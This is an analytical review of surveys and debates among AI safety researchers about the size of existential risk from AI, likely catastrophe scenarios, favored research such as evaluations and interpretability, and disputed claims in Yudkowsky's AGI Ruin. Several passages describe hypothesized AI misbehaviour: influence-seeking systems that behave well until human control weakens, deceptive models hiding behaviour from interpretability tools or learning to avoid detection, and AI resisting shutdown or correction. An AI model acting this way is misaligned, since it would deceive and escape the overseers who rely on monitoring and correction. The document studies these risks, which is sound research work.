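AI Impacts gave different respondents different versions of its extinction question, and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10%.

Bensinger's word "drastically" was more open to interpretation. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he said he would count the loss of 10% of humanity's total potential as an existential catastrophe. A reader replied with a passage from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the term only when most of that potential is gone and very little remains. A researcher who expects a pleasant future that falls a third short of the best possible one should give a high answer on Bensinger's reading and a low one on Ord's. Bensinger thought the difference hardly mattered if AI catastrophes nearly always destroy almost everything of value, but said he would probably put a number in the question if he ran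 the survey again.

Several respondents estimated how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One answered 50% to the second question but thought that "maybe my answer is more like 15%" on the most plausible narrow reading. The person who answered 96% would have said about 85% if the question excluded disasters caused by developers who didn't care what their AI did.

These ambiguities may help explain why Bensinger's median was three times the 10% that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett found, though their mean was higher than their median, at 23%. The number of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey can't fully explain the gap, because people at other named employers still had a median of 26%. Bensinger suggested that the two surveys also reached different kinds of people. His went to OpenAI and DeepMind, while the other included several smaller groups for which AGI wasn't the main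 concern.

Respondents may also adjust their answers to avoid looking strange. One person who took the other team's survey remembered feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, though they gave their real figure anyway. A reader who collects such estimates found that the results of Bensinger's anonymous survey were about the fourth highest of some fifteen, and considered whether people tone down their views in public. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than his, so embarrassment explains at most part of the difference.

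The size of the harm matters even more than these details. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Someone could accept that figure and still think human extinction is very unlikely.

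A forecast may also depend on a condition that other people leave out when they repeat the forecast. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). A reader can't turn this into an overall probability without knowing how likely he thinks it is that alignment will improve first. Axios also says that inside an AI company, an estimate of 10% can express enormous uncertainty. Someone who gives that figure might say 5% or 20% on another day.

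### Which catastrophe researchers expect

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed people working on AI safety or governance, and in 2021 they published a summary as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability that it had happened through each of five scenarios or through something else.

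- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. This is the closest of the five to Yudkowsky's account.
- *Influence-seeking AI*: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well for as long as this helps them, then turn against people when something weakens human control. Christiano had described this scenario and the next one.
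- *Easily measured goals*: AI systems pursue things that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people gradually lose some of their influence over the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot police officer that lowers the crime rate by making crimes hard to report.
- *War*: people fight a catastrophic war that AI has made more likely or more destructive. For instance, one country might attack another before its rival can gain a decisive military advantage from AI.
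- *Misuse*: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. Terrorists might use it to design a weapon, or a dictatorship might use it to make its rule permanent.

The group as a whole rated the five scenarios about equally likely. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

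Most respondents favored some scenarios over others. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. About three-quarters of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, and about half did so for at least two. The medians were similar because respondents favored different scenarios, and their differences cancelled out.

The team measured disagreement as the average distance between respondents' answers and the mean answer. That distance would be zero if everyone agreed, and about 28 percentage points if respondents split into six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, or roughly a third to two-thirds of the distance for six such camps. Respondents also weren't very sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty).

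The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The same people's median for any AI catastrophe was 10%, which suggests about 5% for misaligned AI alone. Multiplying medians isn't strictly valid, and some of the "other" scenarios also involved misaligned AI. Still, Bensinger's second question was about much the same danger and had a median of 30%, so the two surveys may be even further apart than their headline figures suggest.

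In 2020, 69% of the researchers who answered said they had lowered their probability for the first scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that this didn't necessarily mean respondents had come to doubt a fast takeoff. They may instead have thought of other disasters that could happen first.

Astral Codex Ten, drawing on the team's non-public full paper, reports that individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. People who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and technical people about AI that pursues the wrong goals, but the difference was only about 10% against 15%, so a person's job explains little of the disagreement over scenarios. The article wrongly describes the 10% median as the probability that unaligned AI will lead to human extinction. The figure also includes war, misuse and futures in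 which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential.

A reader pointed out that the definition would also cover a nuclear war in 2050 that happened because nobody had built an aligned AGI capable of preventing it. The team had meant to include such cases but admitted that respondents might not have understood this. They also said that their scenarios overlapped. A summary for Shah's Alignment Newsletter gave the disagreement over scenarios as one more reason not to take Bensinger's percentages too seriously.

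### AI experts outside the field

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. About 10% (111) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only about 9% worked on AI safety, so the survey provides little evidence about disagreement among alignment researchers, but it helps to show how they differ from other AI experts.

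Field asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for seven of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
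| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

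The first column seems to rest on about seven people, since every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh. Academics were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, but far more likely to think people could always turn it off.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, which he calls distinct worldviews, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought AI would be a tool without goals also tended to think that it could be turned off and that others exaggerate the risks. People who expected AI to have drives for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned. The analysis shows which beliefs go together, but it doesn't show that experts divide into two separate camps, and many held views from both sides. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned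 about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his detailed results, 63% of the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name of, *instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky's point that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gain power. Another 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. His abstract overstates the unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it.

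People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers also tend to both know the concept and worry about the risks, so even a few of them in a small sample can produce part of the correlation.

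Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. He gave each participant one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was too small to settle much, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Each text also took under five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn the subject.

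AI Impacts' results also fit poorly with Field's explanation, since people who had hardly thought about the subject were as worried as everyone else, judging by the median. Unfamiliarity is an even poorer explanation for the disagreement among people who work on AI risk. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Shah and Christiano had all spent years on these arguments and still disagreed, and Bensinger's respondents, who studied long-term AI risk for a living, gave answers from about 2% to 98%. Knowing the concepts may persuade some people that the danger is worth studying, but it doesn't make them agree on how large it is.

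### The range in 2021 and in 2026

The figures from 2020 and 2021 predate ChatGPT and recent AI agents, so they don't show what researchers think now. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off. The closest later figures come from a survey of people due to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk in February 2026. The organizers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 people who allowed the organizers to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

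These numbers look similar to Bensinger's, but they can't show whether opinion has changed, because different people answered a different question. An AI model wrote most of the organizers' report, though they say they checked every claim by hand. One reader objected that the organizers had selected people who shared a particular outlook. The attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

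Some of Bensinger's respondents were about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and some were more optimistic than any of his opponents sounded in the 2021 conversations. But half put the risk from misaligned AI at 30% or less. That is closer to Shah's view, that failure is a serious possibility but far from certain, than to Yudkowsky's. Because Yudkowsky took part in all the conversations, readers could easily think that near-certainty of doom was more common in the field than it was.

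About 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 37% expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own. These views hardly appeared in the conversations, where Yudkowsky and his opponents argued about how hard it would be to control a powerful planner and all assumed that people would eventually build one.

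## Which problems and research directions researchers favor

Two researchers who both put the risk from AI at 30% may still choose very different work, such as testing models before companies release them or studying the mathematics of how agents make decisions. In four exercises between 2023 and 2026, organizers asked people in the field what worried them and which research they would back. All four used small or self-selected groups, so patterns that recur across them deserve more trust than any single figure.

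### The problems they worry about

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts. The research organization FAR AI published the results in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). He worked from a standard list of questions but let people talk about what mattered to them. The interviewees included Ngo and Cotra, who both took part in the 2021 conversations, and Cottier, who drew the 2019 diagram with Shah.

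McLean asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Seven people accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system takes control of the world, and two rejected it. McLean counted only the views people expressed, and he didn't cover every subject in every interview, so some or all of the other eight may also have found a takeover plausible. The total could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

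Alex Turner, one of the skeptics, said that AI systems had not turned out to be "literal genies" that misread every request. He could ask a model for a short script and get what he had in mind without listing all his requirements. He thought an AI might still take over, but only because a person had told it to. His example is good evidence that models understand what people want, but Yudkowsky doubts whether they will care about it.

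Other interviewees worried more about AI's effects on society than about a hostile machine. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of AI permanently concentrating wealth and power at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that banks and courts would come to depend on AI systems that don't reliably follow social rules, and that people would then stop trusting those institutions. Four people expected a chain of events too complicated to describe simply.

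In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked researchers and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum about *s-risk*, the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale. A panel of 14 researchers first rated 14 statements in private, from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Forum readers then voted on the same statements and one more, with about 96 votes on each. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, the panel leaned toward the view that extra work on s-risk was worth more than extra work on existential risk (an average of +1.2), while the forum readers leaned against it (−1.2).

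The choice of panelists probably explains much of that gap. In a comment, Howie Lempel counted about five panelists who mainly studied animal welfare or the possible sentience of digital minds, one who worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more with similar interests. He doubted anyone would say that nearly half of core alignment researchers worked on such subjects. CaML agreed and added a warning near the top of its report, which had first mentioned the problem only in the caveats at the end. The forum readers aren't a representative sample of alignment researchers either, since anyone on the forum could vote and Scott Alexander had shared the polls with his blog's audience.

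### The research they rate highest

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed ranking. The team divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Many of the invitees had written papers that the team used as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded, about half of them academics.

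Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 to 5. The first, on *importance*, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on *tractability*, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked 76 areas and left out 29 that had too few ratings.

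| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | Testing for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
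| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

The order at the top could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of the first area, and if one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, it would have fallen to sixth. The sixth area's rating is more reliable because it comes from 16 people who largely agreed. The broad pattern is clearer than the exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating models, detecting problems or monitoring systems, while the bottom three are theoretical questions about how neural networks learn.

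AE Studio had found a similar preference a year earlier. Berg and colleagues report that its respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by ways of adjusting today's kinds of models, such as further training to remove deception. Respondents were less excited about having AI solve alignment, an approach Ngo and Shah had defended in 2021. They were least excited about theory, in which AE Studio included corrigibility and provably safe designs.

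McLean asked his interviewees which research would reduce existential risk the most. Six named *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers, and two spoke against it. Four named *black-box evaluations*, which test a model's behavior without looking inside, and four named research that would help governments regulate AI.

The three groups formed in different ways, so recruitment probably doesn't explain their shared enthusiasm for evaluations. All three worked between 2023 and early 2025, when researchers had capable models to test but few agents that could work for long without help. Their preferences may have changed since then.

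### Whether interpretability can catch a deceptive AI

Evan Hubinger told McLean that interpretability was essential because he considered deception the main danger. Developers can change how they train a model to try to prevent deception, but they can't currently tell whether a given change makes it more or less likely. He thought they would have to look inside the model to find out.

Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted the field to put more of its effort into black-box tests. Cotra thought these could provide up to 85% of what people needed. Supporters of interpretability hoped to reach 100%, but she said this would take breakthroughs that might not come in time.

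The ratings that O'Brien and colleagues collected show a similar split. They measured disagreement by *variance*, which is zero if everyone gives the same rating and about 4 if half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. The average variance of the two ratings was 0.44 for testing and applying interpretability methods, but 2.56, the second highest of all, for working out what the features and circuits inside a network do. Raters apparently agreed that interpretability methods should be tested, but disagreed about the value of one of the field's main lines of research.

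Raters disagreed most about the importance of building AI systems whose safety people can verify from the design (variance 2.80). The published average and variance imply that seven or eight of the 12 raters gave this area a 5, three or four gave it a 1 or a 2, and at most two gave it a 3 or a 4. Few raters therefore held the mildly favorable view that the average of 3.92 suggests.

The newest evidence on interpretability comes from CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), which opened voting to forum readers on 30 July. Among forum readers, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide unwanted behaviours" from interpretability tools, for example by encoding them in several places at once. The panel's average response to the same statement was +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so its members disagreed a good deal.

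The 84% counts everyone who voted above neutral, however slightly, while the panel's figure is an average. If 84 of 100 people voted +1 and 16 voted −2, the average would be only about +0.5, close to the panel's. CaML's chart does show more uncertainty in the panel, but with 14 members, one person's move from −5 to +5 would raise the average by 0.7. The panel's result doesn't show which way alignment researchers lean. Given who was on the panel, it is also weak evidence of what interpretability specialists think.

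Voters may also have interpreted the statement differently. CaML told them to assume that forward-looking statements covered roughly the next two years unless worded otherwise, but the statement didn't specify how good the tools were or how often the AI had to succeed. Voters would agree whether they thought a clever AI could fool today's tools once or any tool every time. One panelist expected a serious problem only if developers applied strong training pressure or let the AI influence training. For instance, developers who penalize a model whenever a tool detects deception may teach it to avoid detection. Another panelist expected an arms race, which could support either agreement or disagreement.

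Voters had similar trouble with other statements. In a comment on CaML's polls, one forum user wrote that his answers "could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on definitions" and that he would give the results very little weight. Another changed an answer considerably after learning what the organizers meant. Tidmarsh said the organizers had deliberately left a phrase about research on AI consciousness vague, because a stricter definition would have made people consider further questions about where money should go.

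Forum readers' answers varied most on whether the AI safety community neglects nonhuman suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Some people took "neglects" to mean relative to how much suffering is at stake, and others relative to how much attention most people give it, so two people could agree on all the facts and vote on opposite sides.

### What they think the field gets wrong

McLean's last question was about the field's mistakes. The table shows how many people raised each of the main complaints, and some people raised several.

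| Complaint | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| The field relies too much on abstract arguments about AI risk | 9 |
| It is too insular | 8 |
| It communicates badly with the wider world | 6 |
| The companies that safety concerns helped to create are probably a bad thing | 5 |
| Too many people follow a few leaders | 4 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 |
| The field neglected the public and governments for too long | 3 |

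The first complaint was mainly about the arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Turner thought people had trusted loose analogies and failed to look for ways to test them. Jamie Bernardi said that early theorists had pictured an AI reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas progress had come from enormous amounts of training data. Ngo had objected in 2021 that Yudkowsky's abstractions yielded few predictions, and many of the interviewees shared his view.

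McLean approached several MIRI staff, but none was available to reply. Hubinger partly defended the institute's theoretical research. He said that when MIRI did much of this work, researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. By the time of his interview, he thought all the best work was empirical. On his account, researchers shifted toward experiments because better models made them possible, so the shift does not show that the theorists were wrong.

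AE Studio's respondents preferred evaluations and interpretability but didn't think these would be enough. They generally disagreed that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that current projects covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. In McLean's interviews, three people favored slowing down in some way, but three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. A person can want slower progress and still expect a campaign to backfire, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

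### What researchers get wrong about their colleagues

Berg and colleagues at AE Studio asked most of their questions about alignment twice. Respondents first rated a statement such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment". Later they rated a version that began "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes". The survey team could then compare what respondents believed with what respondents thought the community believed.

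Respondents predicted the order of their colleagues' research preferences well. They did worse on the following subjects:

- *Timelines.* Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought that most of the community did.
- *Capabilities.* They expected colleagues to see making AI more capable and making it safe as incompatible goals. In fact, most respondents rejected that view, and also rejected the claim that nobody should do alignment research that might advance AI's abilities.
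- *Optimism.* They were more hopeful that the field would make significant progress before AGI than they thought other people were.
- *Intelligence.* They overestimated by about 2.5 times how much the community values high intelligence, and underestimated how much it values hard work and the ability to collaborate.

Researchers can hope for significant progress and still doubt that the field is on track, because it could learn a great deal before AGI without finding a solution.

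Researchers' own answers can differ greatly from their predictions of the community's answers even when nobody is mistaken. If 60 out of 100 researchers disagree with a statement, 40 agree, and everyone knows this, all 100 should predict that the community disagrees. The predictions would be unanimous although the researchers were split. A prediction that favors the side opposite the majority's actual view is better evidence of a false belief, and Berg and colleagues found such predictions for timelines and capabilities.

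The respondents may also have differed from the community they had in mind. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two or more years in the field. If more senior researchers expected AGI sooner, the predictions might have been right about the community even though they didn't match the respondents' own views. The predictions about research were accurate, which suggests that respondents were thinking of people like themselves. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

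AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists reported that they considered AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* called this overstated. In the commenter's much larger samples, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare was well behind both.

If researchers do hold these false beliefs, one might drop a useful project that could also make AI more capable, expecting colleagues to disapprove. McLean's interviews support the finding that many colleagues wouldn't disapprove. When he asked whether a line of research might speed up AI, people often objected to the question because almost any useful safety work could do so. Cotra was willing to accept some acceleration in return for a much better understanding of AI and more control over it. Berg and colleagues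 suggest that researchers are relaxed about this because AI is already advancing so fast that their own contribution would hardly matter.

The timeline result is too old to describe current opinion. Berg (2024) invited people in February 2024 to take part in *Survey for alignment researchers*, so the five years would end in early 2029. Respondents answered before reasoning models and the long-running agents of 2026 came out, and many have probably changed their minds.

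### Popular research and the disputes of 2021

The popularity of a research direction partly reflects what people can do now. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress in them is quick, measurable and prestigious. AE Studio has a stake in this explanation, since it promotes neglected approaches and expects most of its own to fall into the unpopular theoretical group. But O'Brien and colleagues' survey ratings give the explanation some support. The table shows how their respondents rated several ideas connected with the 2021 conversations.

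| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 | 4 |
| Studying misalignment in simplified models | 4.07 | 3.86 | 22 | 14 |
| Debate between AIs | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 | 10 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 | 8 |
| Christiano's method of building on weaker AIs | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 | 9 |
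| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 | 10 |
| Agents that are part of the world they reason about | 3.55 | 3.09 | 59 | 11 |

Getting a model to reveal what it knows ranked 39th, while evaluation methods ranked 14th, although raters of the former considered their area slightly more important than raters of the latter considered theirs. The gap in rank came from tractability, on which evaluation methods scored 4.20 and getting a model to reveal what it knows scored 3.25. Debate, which Shah had described to Yudkowsky, scored almost as high on importance as evaluation methods. Even the last two areas, which are close to MIRI's traditional research, scored above the neutral value of 3. The low ranks largely reflect doubts about what $10 million could achieve in two years, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of tractability puts long-term work at a disadvantage.

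The survey's definition of importance also prevents its scores from separating research on large accidents from research on the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and his opponents were arguing about. Someone who thinks a research area could prevent an accident that kills 200 people can choose "strongly agree", and someone who thinks it could prevent human extinction can't choose anything higher. This limit may have helped tests for weapons and cyberattack abilities reach the top five.

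Respondents also rated areas they had chosen themselves, and people tend to think their own field matters. An area with many enthusiastic specialists can score highly even if no one else favors it. McLean's interviewees raised a related worry, that too many people follow a few leaders. If researchers choose their work this way, agreement among 125 of them is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently.

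The favored research bears on some of the cruxes from 2021. Forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help show whether AI advances gradually enough for people to prepare. Monitoring AI agents and controlling untrusted models would make it safer to use AI for alignment research, as Ngo and Shah hoped to do. Interpretability is the most direct way to investigate Yudkowsky's question of what is inside a network that appears to behave well. Simplified models with a known flaw let researchers study how bad behavior spreads beyond what they trained into the model.

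There is less sign of work on corrigibility, the readiness of a capable AI to accept correction. O'Brien and colleagues don't mention it in any of the 105 headings they used, and AE Studio placed it in the least popular group. Cottier told McLean that he wanted research on off-switches, partly because engineers design data centers to keep running through power failures. Such research would help people shut a system down, but it wouldn't stop a capable system from trying to prevent the shutdown.

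The ranking also omits tests of how well AI can automate AI research, which bear on the dispute over takeoff. O'Brien and colleagues excluded the area because too few people in this small survey rated it, not because it scored low.

The value of the popular research depends partly on who was right in the 2021 debates. Cotra described a hopeful case in which tests on GPT-4 and its successors show a trend toward danger before anyone builds GPT-7, giving developers time to improve security, warn the government and carry out plans they have already written. This requires gradual progress and models that don't hide what they can do, both of which Yudkowsky doubted.

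Researchers may favor evaluations because they are optimistic about gradual progress, or because they see no better options. Survey organizers could test this by asking the same people how fast they expect takeoff to be and which research they favor. If those who expected a sudden jump favored evaluations as strongly as those who expected gradual progress, the preference would have little to do with the cruxes of 2021.

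## Maps and scored lists of disputed claims

A survey can record that a researcher expects a sudden jump in AI's abilities and also favors evaluations, but it can't show whether one opinion is a reason for the other. People who make crux maps try to show such connections by drawing an arrow wherever the answer to one question would noticeably change the odds of something else. Two people who want different research can follow the arrows back to the question that divides them.

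### Following a path through the 2019 diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by Cottier and Shah, contains a diagram with boxes for hypotheses, arguments, approaches and scenarios. Its notes cover fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question. The arrows for the answers are labelled "yes", "no" or "defer", and some have a reason written beside them. "Defer" is for people who find a question too confused to answer yet. For example, some researchers think nobody understands agency well enough to predict whether the first AGI will be an agent.

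That question starts one of the main paths. Someone who answers yes expects the first AGI to behave like a single agent with open-ended goals. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes the main alternative, in which many specialized AI services together reach superhuman ability and none of them is a general agent.

A reader who expects an agent next considers whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognize or anticipate. Cottier and Shah think this depends a good deal on the previous answer, because an agent might find a way around each safeguard or behave well until it can win. They associate this worry mostly with MIRI. A reader who shares it can't count on correcting mistakes along the way, so the path leads to "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", or near certainty that a system is safe before using it. If the reader also thinks this requires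 a much deeper understanding of intelligence, foundational research is the natural choice. A reader who expects services has more reason to choose the box for using feedback to correct course.

The diagram can also show what an argument leaves out. It has a separate box for agents that appear by accident, for instance because training produces a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which Cottier and Shah call *mesa-optimisation*. Arguing that developers have no good reason to build agents therefore doesn't rule out agents altogether.

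Cottier and Shah gave four examples of the uncontroversial premises they left out:

- A mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*).
- Human values are too complicated for a simple rule to capture.
- A system that pushes hard on an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to find the cases where the measure is wrong.
- People will use AI in situations where a failure could be catastrophic.

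Not everyone now accepts the first of these, orthogonality. In April 2026 a forum user called lc, who says he is not an alignment researcher, published *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's arguments. One commenter wrote that orthogonality "doesn't actually seem to be true", because the AIs that companies were building seemed to have fairly human goals. Another answered that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones training will produce. That answer is correct, but it also means we can infer little about real systems from the premise.

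The diagram's arrows are harder to interpret than its boxes. When a reader asked why an arrow led from agents to humans losing out economically, one of the authors replied that after a few months they could no longer be certain of the original reason. The same author said that an arrow the reader had suggested might make sense, but that the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the authors wanted to keep the diagram tidy.

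In October 2021 another reader found more gaps in the diagram. For example, it had no arrow from AI services to the use of feedback, although good tools should make mistakes easier to correct. The reader had begun rebuilding it in software that calculates with probabilities, then paused to ask whether anyone still used the diagram.

### Adding probabilities

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) had already begun something similar on a larger scale. It planned to extend the 2019 diagram and then add experts' probabilities to it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of posts that began in August 2021, presented a preliminary map for experts to comment on. Most of the numerical work was still only planned at that point.

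Researchers can use numbers to check whether a disputed question is a crux. Suppose two researchers agree that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if AI's abilities jump suddenly and 20% if they don't. The first puts the chance of a jump at 30%, and so estimates the overall risk at 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The second puts the chance of a jump at 70% and gets an overall risk of 62%. If they agreed on the chance of a jump, they would agree on the risk.

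Now suppose both think that catastrophe is 45% likely after a jump and 35% likely otherwise. Their overall estimates are then 38% and 42%, so their disagreement about the jump hardly matters, though it is as large as before. The gap between their overall estimates equals the gap between their probabilities of a jump multiplied by how much a jump changes the probability of catastrophe. This is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the first case and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 in the second. A map that links the two claims with an unnumbered arrow looks the same in both cases.

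The MTAIR project published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, in June 2022, based on an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. By then it had a first version of its software, which could accept probability estimates. The project aimed to build a tool for exploring the arguments and making plans, so its main product was a structure for other people's estimates. This structure helps only if people with opposing views agree to enter their estimates.

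Building a map by hand is also slow. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to extract formal probabilistic models from written arguments. This could save a lot of reading. But writers leave many assumptions unstated, and even the people who drew the 2019 diagram forgot why they had included one arrow. A program working from the text has to infer these assumptions and reasons or omit them.

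### Bensinger's sixteen entries

Bensinger's March 2022 list, as copied in *What is AI alignment about?*, has sixteen entries under five headings, and some entries contain several questions.

| Heading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 2 | What kind of difficulty is it? Which plans could work? |
| Deployment | 2 | Should people plan for one large disruptive act, or for a slow spread of regulations and agreements? |
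| Information spread | 1 | How secret should ideas be if they would also make AI more capable? |
| Path to AGI | 9 | How far off is AGI? Will there be warning shots, and would they help? |
| Actors | 2 | Will a large organization, a startup, an academic group or a government build AGI first? |

More than half the entries are about the path to AGI. Cottier and Shah hadn't tried to cover when AGI would arrive, and they mostly kept to technical questions. Bensinger added political questions and some forecasting questions that had come up in the conversations. One entry is about whether AGI, if it comes from a new approach, would arrive while a few people on the fringe are trying the idea or after large corporations have adopted it. Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about much the same thing when they discussed whether AGI would come out of a crowded field.

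But no entry directly covers whether AGI will be an agent with goals, which Cottier and Shah had called a strong crux. That question could come under the "central obstacles" to alignment, but a reader would have to know that already.

### Yudkowsky's 43 claims and DeepMind's ratings

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered claims about why he expects AGI to kill everyone. The first nine set out the problem, the next 27 concern technical difficulties, and the last seven criticize the field and the world's preparations. He settled for what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants" after trying several times to write something better organized. Those attempts failed because readers had different objections and each wanted a different point addressed first.

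He also said he would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that developers aren't on course to manage even that.

Many of the claims depend on one another. For example, claims 4 to 7 and claim 9 are steps in his argument for a pivotal act. The argument starts from the claim that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI (4), adds that weak, safe systems don't solve the problem (5), and ends with the danger of running a system strong enough for the act (9). Someone who rejects claim 4 has little reason to accept the later steps.

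Two months later, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated all 43 claims on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Victoria Krakovna, who ran the exercise, published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The team picked out the claims that drew the most agreement, disagreement and controversy.

| Result | Number of claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2). Corrigibility goes against consequentialist reasoning (23). |
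| Most disagreement | 4 | A pivotal act is necessary (6). A world that was going to survive would probably have a plan by now (42). |
| Most controversial | 16 | The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI (4). Abilities generalize further than alignment (21). No plan that people can check is powerful enough to save the world (30). |
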